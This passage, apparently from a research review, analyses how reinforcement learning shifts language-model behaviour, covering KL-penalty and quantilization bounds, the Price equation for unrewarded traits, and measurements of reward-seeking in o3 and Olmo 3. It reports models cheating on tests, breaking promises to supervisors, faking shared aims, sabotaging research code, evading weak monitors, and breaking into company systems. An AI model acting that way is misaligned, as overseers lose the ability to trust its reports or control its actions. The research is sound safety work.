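Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three simulated environments where the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for example, an agent could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers that imitated the highest-scoring human runs did better by the intended measure than agents that maximized the score, but they clearly beat plain imitation of all the human runs in only one environment. Carey also shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how much benefit the score can leave out. If the score can omit unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

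Taylor's bound covers a single choice, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent picks from the top 10% of actions 20 times in a row, some sequences can become 10²⁰ times as likely. To keep the bound over a long task, the agent would have to choose among whole plans rather than single actions.

### How large a ratio long tasks require

Suppose a base model does serious harm in one run in a million. In the earlier 20-decision example, training made a successful run about 700,000 times as likely. With M = 700,000, the upper bound on the trained model's rate of serious harm is 70%.

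The actual rate could be far lower, because the bound allows for harmful runs gaining as much probability as successful ones. That happens if the grader counts harmful runs as successes. If it gives them no reward, training may make them rarer.

A smaller M would give a stronger guarantee against harm, but the same proof shows that it would also limit success. With M = 10, serious harm could occur in at most one run in 100,000, but the model could complete the 20-decision task only about that often. The bound is useful when the base model succeeds far more often than it does harm. If it succeeds once in 1,000 runs and does serious harm once in a billion, M = 1,000 allows reliable success and limits serious harm to at most one run in a million.

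This gap is hard to rely on for long tasks. The base model's success rate falls quickly as tasks get longer, so training needs a larger M. The base model's rate of harm may also be low mainly because it seldom gets far enough to do any, and training removes that obstacle. Confirming such a low rate by sampling is as impractical as confirming the rate of rare successes.

Limiting the ratio at each token still allows a long run of tokens to become far more likely. If every token can become at most 1% more likely, a run of 1,000 tokens can become about 21,000 times as likely, and a run of 10,000 tokens about 10⁴³ times.

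### What a KL penalty does

Developers rarely cap the likelihood ratio of each trajectory. If they restrain the model at all, they usually use a KL penalty. The optimal policy under this penalty gives each trajectory a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(reward/β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof of this result for whole agent trajectories. If the environment responds at random, a policy can only approximate this distribution, because it can't make lucky responses more likely.

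Korbak and colleagues interpret this optimum as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. The base model is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. A trajectory that started out rare becomes common only if the evidence for it is strong. In the extreme case, a prohibition gives unwanted outputs a weight of zero and leaves the relative probabilities of all others unchanged. A prohibition removes a harm completely, but only if developers can recognize that harm.

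The coefficient β determines how much reward is needed to justify a given move away from the base model. If one trajectory earns 1 more than another, the optimal policy multiplies the base model's odds of the first over the second by about 2.7 when β is 1, by 22,000 when β is 0.1, and by 10⁴³⁴ when β is 0.001. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no trajectory's likelihood ratio can exceed the factor for that β. The penalty therefore caps M, but at small β the cap is too high to provide any protection.

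*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) explains that with a pass-or-fail reward and a very small β, the optimum approaches the base model's distribution of successful runs. The trained model would then do harm as often as the base model does when it succeeds. This is reassuring for tasks the base model normally completes honestly, but not for tasks where most of its successes are cheats. For example, if the base model solves a hard task honestly once in 10 million runs and fools the tests once in 100,000, about 99% of its passing runs are cheats, and the optimal trained model would cheat about 99% of the time.

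### Limiting the average instead of the maximum

KL divergence is an average, so a model can have a low divergence and still make a few trajectories vastly more likely. If the probability of harm rises from p to q, the divergence between the models must be at least

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The table uses this formula to compare the two kinds of limit for a base model that does harm once in a million runs.

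| Limit on the trained model | Highest possible rate of harm |
|---|---|
| No run more than 2.7 times as likely | 2.7 in a million |
| No run more than 22,000 times as likely | 2.2% |
| Average divergence of 1 nat per run | 9.5% |
| Average divergence of 10 nats per run | 76% |
| Average divergence of 20 nats per run | 100% |

A ratio of 2.7 corresponds to 1 nat and a ratio of 22,000 to 10 nats, so the first and third rows have the same numerical limit, as do the second and fourth. For the same limit, capping every run is much safer than capping the average.

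The penalty also puts more pressure on a model's wording than on its decisions. Suppose an agent's chance of deleting some backups rises from 1% to 99%. If a single token determines that choice, the change adds about 4.5 nats to the penalty. Small changes of wording that average 0.05 nats over 1,000 tokens add 50. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) similarly argues that the penalty on the text of an attempted solution grows with its length, but the penalty on the decision to accept or revise it does not. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) finds the same weakness in training that rewards agreement with the model's most common answer. Changing only the final answer adds much less to the penalty than changing the reasoning that leads to it.

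### What developers do with the penalty now

The penalty became common in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the outputs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy may exploit the reward model's errors if it maximizes the score alone. RLVR has no reward model to exploit, and many of its developers have dropped the penalty.

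*DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning can move far from its starting point, which makes the restriction unnecessary. *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in omitting it, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) also sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero. *LORE* (2025), a model that judges the relevance of search results, dropped the penalty so that the model could explore more freely after supervised training had taught it the output format.

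Other recipes keep a penalty but measure distance from a model that has been trained further than the base model. *Clearing the FoG* (2026), which trains agents to search a database of linked facts, uses a penalty coefficient of 0.03 and a reference model that has already learned from another model's runs. *BIRD-RL* (2026), which trains agents to work with databases, uses the model from the previous training stage as its reference. *Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval* (2026) reduces the penalty's weight during training.

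When developers replace the reference model during training, the changes permitted in each period multiply together. R1-Zero's training replaced it every 400 updates, which divided the run into 26 periods. If each period doubled the probability of some trajectory, that probability would rise by a factor of about 67 million over the run.

Clipping doesn't limit the total change either. Under DAPO's settings, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 1% to above 1.28% in one round, but the next round starts from the new probability. After 18 such rounds, the probability could reach 85%.

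Even recipes with a fixed reference model may not reach the optimum that Korbak and colleagues describe. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), one common way of computing the penalty pushes the parameters in a systematically wrong direction. This method also gave worse results than correct versions when used to train Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics.

Experiments with imperfect rewards give little reason to rely on the KL penalty. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a weaker judge model, with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models according to internal signals such as their own confidence. This led to collapse, which a KL coefficient of 0.005 delayed but did not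 prevent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reviewed earlier evidence and noted that explicit penalties often changed little compared with stopping training at the same KL divergence.

A much stronger penalty has its own drawbacks. *ARMOR* (2026) tested penalties in continued training, after models had begun to overoptimize. With weaker penalties, models still abandoned useful lines of reasoning, while β = 1 discouraged all changes, whether or not they helped.

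### An imitator is not the people it imitates

Even a strict limit on divergence from the base model may not keep a trained model close to human conduct. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a base model that imitates people can't be certain what they would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it must give some probability to actions they would never take. Reinforcement learning can then make those actions more likely.

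A policy can be close to a model trained to imitate people without being close to the people themselves. Suppose people never take some harmful action, but the model takes it once in 1,000 times. For that action, a policy identical to the model has a likelihood ratio of 1 relative to the model and an infinite ratio relative to people. The harm bound still holds, but it limits harm relative to the model's rate instead of the human rate of zero.

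Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behavior and gives more weight to simpler ones. They prove that once something simple and unprecedented happens, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while diverging only a little from the imitator in total.

The proof takes any explanation of how people act and adds the clause "after this new event, maximize the reward". The original and amended explanations fit all past data equally well, because the event has never happened. If the clause takes 20 extra bits to write as a program, the imitator gives the amended explanation at least 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) of the original's weight. Switching to the reward-maximizing policy then adds at most about 14 nats of KL divergence from the imitator, however long the agent continues.

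More data from people leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but it doesn't remove the problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model that had only been pretrained. One copy played a student in a conversation, and an agent built on another copy played the teacher. A separate sentiment classifier scored the student's replies, and the agent earned more reward the more positive they were. An ordinary per-token penalty was hard to tune because the agent either ignored it once it found a good strategy or never learned one. So they built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation.

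With 20 nats of divergence from the pretrained model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Most of the divergence came early, when the teacher switched to silence, and staying silent added little. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat version 85% of the time and to the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

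Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent had probably moved further from human writers than from the base model. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, although the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence over a whole run.

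The experiment is a limited test of the theorem. Silence is simple, but not because it maximizes reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies tend to be simple. The damage was also minor, and the researchers discarded one of seven agents because it had learned too little. More importantly, the theorem proves that a suitable policy exists, but training still has to find it. An agent can easily find silence by chance, but it is much less likely to find a plan of 20 unlikely steps that way.

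Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of how people act and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action 5%, 1% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The resulting probabilities may add up to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, the imitator never makes an action more likely than people would, so limiting an agent's divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as applying the same limit to its divergence from people. Nobody knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model, and people would always have to be available to help.

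### Harmful strategies that are hard to find

A human-like starting point offers some protection because the discovery threshold applies to harmful strategies too. If a harmful plan has a probability of one in a trillion on the training tasks, and no other training raises that probability, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would have about a one in 190,000 chance of producing the plan even once.

A KL penalty strengthens this protection. *SAGE* (2026) argues that the penalty makes lines of reasoning the reference model rarely samples effectively inaccessible. *CARE-RFT* (2026) argues that the penalty can overwhelm the reward when a token had almost no probability before training. In its experiments, the penalty helped models keep their factual accuracy and calibration but reduced their gains in mathematics. Both papers treat the restriction as a fault because rare reasoning can be valuable,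 but it should also make rare harmful reasoning harder to learn.

Staying close to the pretrained model protects best against elaborate plans that earn no reward until they are complete. It works less well if part of the plan earns a reward, or if training makes each habit in the plan common separately, as with the agent that learned to search widely and to run unfamiliar scripts. Simple misconduct, such as editing a test so that it always passes, may never have been rare enough to be hard to discover.

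### Staying close without a penalty

A model trained with reinforcement learning can also stay fairly close to its starting point without a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on three language tasks using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use) and on a simulated robot task. Reinforcement learning used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. As it improved the new skill, scores on unrelated tests of knowledge, truthfulness and programming hardly changed. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning lost more of their old skills to reach similar results on the new one.

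How much a model forgot depended mainly on its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task and averaged over the starting model's outputs. Divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small network that sorted digits into odd and even. The network could correctly label an even digit with any even digit, so many different solutions were equally accurate. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained it on supervised labels chosen to require the smallest possible divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

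The paper attributes the advantage to training on the model's own outputs. Fine-tuning a model only on its own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that also learned from wrong answers did not. The paper also proves, under idealized conditions, that among policies that always succeed, policy gradient training reaches the one that diverges least from the starting model.

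This preference for nearby solutions doesn't determine which strategy the model will use. In Geodesic's three-option model, one of two equally good strategies was twice as common as the other before training and about 50 times as common afterward. By the formula for KL divergence, the final policy is only about 0.3 nats further from the starting policy than one with the same success rate and the original two-to-one ratio. If the more common strategy were harmful outside training, a nearly minimal divergence would give little assurance of safety.

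Shenfeld and colleagues found evidence that training a model on one task doesn't have to erase its other abilities, perhaps including the caution it learned from earlier safety training. They did not test whether agents behave safely in new situations, and they don't know whether their results hold for the largest models.

On long tasks, even the successful policy closest to the pretrained model can differ from it substantially. If the pretrained model completes a task with probability s, a model that always succeeds must have a KL divergence from it of at least ln(1/s) nats. For the 20-decision task, that is about 14 nats at 50% per decision and 46 nats at 10% per decision. Both exceed the 10 nats that were enough to make Cohen and colleagues' teacher noticeably worse.

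## How tendencies that no one rewarded directly spread through training

A grader for programming tasks may check only whether the code passes its tests. Training with that grader can still change how often a model defers to the user, says that it may be in an evaluation, or breaks a promise. Each update changes the probability of whole outputs, so a property that successful outputs happen to share can become more common along with them.

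### The Price equation

A trait is any property of a model's outputs or reasoning whose frequency researchers can measure through training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* derives an exact equation for how a trait changes in one update.

Let s be an output's trait score, for example 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the factor by which the update multiplies that output's probability, and let Δs be any change in the output's own score. With averages taken over the model's outputs before the update, the trait's average level changes by

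ΔT = E[ω · (s + Δs)] − E[s]

The new probabilities must add up to one, so the average of ω is exactly 1. This means that E[ω · s] − E[s] is the covariance of ω and s, and the equation becomes

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe natural selection. The covariance measures selection, which makes a trait more common if the outputs that have it become more likely. For example, if 20% of outputs have a habit and an update makes those outputs 10% more likely on average, the habit rises to 22%.

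The second term covers changes in the trait itself. It is zero for traits measured from the text alone, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for traits measured inside the network, since training may change how the network represents the same text.

The equation holds for any update from any training method because it follows from the definitions. It doesn't explain why an output gained probability. The trait may have helped earn the reward, or it may only have appeared alongside something that did. Training on other outputs may also have changed parameters that this output depends on. Selective breeding has similar side effects. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness alone in 1959, and within a few generations they also had spotted coats and floppy ears.

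### Rewarding arithmetic and getting deference

The Cambridge researchers first simulated a trait with no effect on the reward. Each of 512 prompts had 16 possible answers, and a hidden quality score determined how often each answer earned a reward. Under GRPO, the trait spread if it was more common among high-quality answers and declined if it was more common among low-quality ones.

They then trained a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each question had four options, and the prompt said another person had suggested one of them. The model had to reply with a single letter and earned a reward only if it was the correct one, whether or not it matched the suggestion. The suggestions were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Each run lasted 100 updates and used 1,600 questions.

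To measure deference, the researchers gave the model 512 other questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and checked whether its answer changed with the suggestion. When at least half of the suggestions in training had been correct, the model ended up following almost every wrong one. When 10% or 25% had been correct, or when training had included no suggestions, changing the suggestion had almost no effect.

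With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess, but one that is right half the time is twice as good. A model this small probably can't do much of this arithmetic without writing out its work, so deference itself earned rewards in training rather than just spreading alongside other rewarded behavior. A model that could already do the sums would gain little from the suggestions, so the same training might not make it deferential.

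The sum of the covariances over a run matched the measured change in deference to within 3.3 percentage points. This agreement shows the researchers sampled enough outputs, but it isn't evidence for a theory of training, since the equation has to hold. They describe the equation as a way to account for past changes. Forecasting changes also requires a rule for how training sets ω, such as the one Reflection used for Beam.

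In another experiment, the researchers tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base through 20 updates on grade-school math. They trained only the layers above the one they measured, which kept the second term of the equation at zero. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and those that correlated with wrong answers became less active. Both groups leveled off after three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving, so the initial correlation predicted the direction of a feature's change but not its size.

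### Why a general tendency can beat local habits

A tendency that helps a little on every task can become more common than habits that help more but only on one kind of task. Suppose a model trains on several kinds of task, each with a local habit that earns rewards only there, such as a trick for one file format. A general strategy, such as working out what the grader checks, earns rewards on all of them. Each local habit starts with a probability of one in 1,000 and gains 0.05 in log-odds from every update on its own kind of task. The general strategy starts at one in a million but gains 0.02 from every update, whatever the kind of task.

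A local habit then needs about 138 updates on its own kind of task to reach 50%, and the general strategy needs about 690 updates of any kind. If there is only one kind of task, the local habit reaches 50% first. With five kinds in equal shares, the local habits also need about 690 updates in total, and with ten they need about 1,380. If the developer can run only 1,000 updates, ten kinds of task are enough for the general strategy to reach 50% while every local habit stays below it.

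The result depends heavily on how well the general strategy carries over from one kind of task to others. If an update on one kind gave the strategy only a tenth of the usual gain on the others, it would need more than 41 kinds of task to get ahead. General strategies can also be good ones, such as checking one's work, which is useful almost everywhere and benefits from the same arithmetic.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can compare and test arguments that used to be purely verbal. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework on different reinforcement learning pipelines and models. The framework predicts that more varied training, with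 the same total compute, favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. Researchers can test this directly by giving copies of one model the same number of training attempts, spread over few or many environments, and comparing the resulting traits.

### Reward-seeking in a toy model

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking, which means doing what one believes the grader will score highly, from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. A well-known game-playing program that drove a boat in circles to collect points was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of a grader. A model that could cheat on a test but holds back because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking without hacking. It behaves as the developers wanted, but it might behave differently if it expected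 no one to check.

Meinke, a researcher at Apollo, also wrote *Physics of RL*, the toy model in which a very rare reward-seeking tendency can become dominant. In each attempt, the AI being trained either reasons about the reward or relies on habits specific to the environment. Each approach has its own success rate, which rises faster the more the AI uses that approach, and either can eventually reach a perfect score.

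Three quantities determine which approach wins. The skill gap is how much better reward-seeking works at the start. Learnability is how fast an approach improves with practice. Transfer is how much practice in one environment changes behavior in another. Meinke distinguishes the transfer of a skill from the transfer of the tendency to use it.

In a single environment, reward-seeking becomes dominant if it starts with an advantage and the local habits don't improve too quickly. Without that advantage, it can still become dominant if it improves fast enough to catch up before the local habits take over. Adding similar environments has the same effect as making everything easier to learn. If skill at reward-seeking transfers especially well between environments, training on enough of them will usually make it dominant.

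Meinke then simulated environments that differed from one another. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplied the number of environments needed by about the same factor. This held when reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

Those conditions may not hold in practice. A commenter on the post suggested that drives tied to a particular context might make the best strategies there easier to notice and learn. Another pointed out that reasoning about the grader takes extra effort, which may not be worthwhile if success still depends on knowing how to do the task. Meinke calls some of the assumptions unrealistic, including that practicing a task without seeking reward doesn't make a model any better at it when it does seek reward. Relaxing this assumption would make it easier for reward-seeking to win out. Meinke also grants that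 even endless training need not produce a reward-seeker, since a model could in principle memorize a good action for every situation it trains on.

### Measuring reward-seeking during o3's training

A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used checkpoints from a capabilities-only reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training.

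Researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned them on invented documents written like ordinary pretraining text. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then attempted the same task. A model that acts on the grader's preferences will be more honest after training on the second set, while one that acts on the leadership's will be more honest after training on the first.

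Models can recognize that they are being tested when a prompt states the preferences, although such a prompt would have been simpler. In one example, a model chose what users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. Reading a model's reasoning can also miss reward-seeking. On evaluations designed to bring out this behavior, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but aimed their final actions at it in 39% to 42%.

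In the main honesty test, the model had made a promise to a supervisor that it had to break to complete a programming task. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards completion | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after the first set of documents as before, which suggests that it already acted as if completion was what counted. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after either set, probably because both mentioned honesty so often. Comparing the two copies removes most of that side effect.

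Højmark and colleagues also taught models about harmless preferences in coding style, such as double quotation marks. The tendency to side with the grader rose during training on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the trend was much stronger in some than in others. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the gap between the copies changed little. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, this gap should have grown too.

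This is good evidence that reinforcement learning strengthened a tendency to follow the grader in this run. The result may not generalize to released models, because these checkpoints lacked the safety training that developers normally add before release. A single run also can't show which feature of training was responsible. The researchers expect reward-seeking to keep growing as developers use more reinforcement learning, because anticipating the grader works in many environments.

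Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval in itself or wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding further changes to its goals. In the discussion of *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, one participant doubted that o3 would seize control of its own reward signal if it could, and thought it had the narrower motive of solving the task in certain coding contexts. The participant still thought the trend could eventually make reinforcement learning unsafe for similar reasons.

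### No such effect in Olmo 3

In a December 2026 blog post, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji reported trying to replicate the o3 result during a course on AI safety research. The effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR.

The result counts against the idea that RLVR always makes a model more reward-seeking. It doesn't contradict the o3 measurements, because the two training processes differ. Before RLVR, Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Either stage could have changed the model's dispositions or the habits available for reinforcement learning to strengthen. OpenAI's run may also have been longer or more varied. If Meinke's model is roughly right, a less varied run can fail to reach the point where reward-seeking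 takes over, and it would then appear to have had no effect.

Olmo may also be less able to infer what a grader rewards, in which case trying to meet the grader's criteria would do little to increase its reward. Because the models, code and documents are public, other researchers can test these explanations by continuing Olmo's training with more environments, or with tasks where anticipating the grader increases reward more.

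RLVR did spread another unrewarded trait in Olmo. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* tracks how often the model says in its reasoning that it may be under evaluation. Two 32-billion-parameter versions had the same base model and training data, but the second had about three more weeks of RLVR and made such remarks about twice as often. The remarks were rare during pretraining, at about 1%. Supervised fine-tuning made them much more common, DPO nearly eliminated them, and RLVR brought them back.

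A model can recognize a test without trying to please its grader, so this finding is compatible with vigji's. But it complicates safety testing, because earlier research cited in the post found that models appear safer when they remark on being evaluated.

### When rewarded cheating spreads

Rewarding a model for one kind of misconduct can produce others. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, through either documents or prompts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in real training environments where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and sabotage research code, although they had not rewarded any of these behaviors.

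Ordinary safety training made this model behave well in conversations but left much of the misconduct in agentic tasks. Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts describe the cheating as acceptable, worked better. The model still learned to cheat, but the broader misconduct largely disappeared. The rewarded actions were the same in both cases, but the wider effects depended on whether those actions were presented as breaking a rule or as permitted. Højmark and colleagues regard inoculation prompting as a partial remedy because later research found that it can still generalize badly.

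Their own study connects cheating with reward-seeking. They compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. Teaching the original model opposite beliefs about its grader shifted its behavior toward the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for the version trained to cheat. This suggests that reward-seeking may spread mainly when training includes tasks on which cheating is rewarded, which is another possible reason for the difference between o3 and Olmo.

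Smaller models can show the wider effect too. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced some of Anthropic's findings with open models, including a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo. Models that had learned about the cheats from prompts produced the worst individual examples of misbehavior, but some models that had learned about them from documents misbehaved more often overall.

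Meinke sees the same kind of generalization in a real incident in which models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No one had rewarded the models for this during training, and Meinke attributes it to the pursuit of a high score. The models may instead have had a general habit of working around obstacles, like OpenAI's persistent model, which could lead to a break-in even if they weren't thinking about a grader. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by changing what a model believes about the score and checking whether it still tries to break in.

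The Cambridge researchers suggest reducing the reward whenever an unwanted trait appears, but this works only as well as the detector. If a monitor catches obvious cheating but misses subtle cheating, the penalty removes the advantage of obvious cheating and leaves subtle cheating as the most rewarded strategy. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) did not penalize detected cheats. They let the resulting updates change only a designated set of parameters, which they deleted after training. This could prevent even cheats that the monitor had missed, presumably because different cheats depend on some of the same changes to the network. They tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

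### Rewarding good conduct

Good conduct can spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, OpenAI's Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for showing beneficial traits in a set of realistic situations they had built. The model improved on dozens of benchmarks of aligned and beneficial behavior, and the gains extended beyond the training domains and persisted under adversarial pressure.

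The same mechanism can produce the opposite of Anthropic's result. If honesty earns a reward in medical questions and in programming, both kinds of task reinforce a general disposition to be honest, while only the medical questions reinforce a habit of honesty limited to medicine. Varied training then favors the general disposition, for the same reason that it can favor reward-seeking. Whether selection strengthens honesty or reward-seeking depends on which traits accompany high rewards.

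The choice of reward can reverse the outcome. Suppose an agent succeeds at 40% of its tasks. In half of its runs it reports any failure honestly, and in the other half it claims success whether or not it succeeded. The table gives the average reward for each kind of run under three graders.

| What the grader rewards | Honest runs | Runs that hide failure | Pressure on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
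| A report of success | 0.4 | 1.0 | Downward |
| Passing the tests, whatever the report | 0.4 | 0.4 | None directly |
| Passing the tests, with half credit for admitting failure | 0.7 | 0.4 | Upward |

The second grader is an ordinary outcome reward. It scores the work correctly, so lying doesn't raise the reward, but it doesn't reward honesty directly either. Honesty will spread if the careful runs that succeed are also honest, but training could spread exaggeration instead if the most persistent runs succeed and tend to end in exaggerated reports.

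Higher scores for good conduct aren't enough to show whether training has strengthened honesty or reward-seeking, because both earn full marks when the grader rewards honesty. For example, once the late o3 checkpoint had learned that its grader rewards honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the early checkpoint. That test alone would suggest that more reinforcement learning had made the model more trustworthy.

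The improvement that Jagadeesh and colleagues found is too broad to be likely to come from a set of narrow, memorized responses, and its persistence under pressure is some evidence of a stable disposition. However, a reward-seeking model could also do well on many benchmarks if it recognized each as something a grader would score. The method used on o3 could help distinguish these explanations. If a model trained for beneficial conduct stayed honest after learning that its grader rewards finishing the task by any means, that would be much better evidence that honesty itself had spread.
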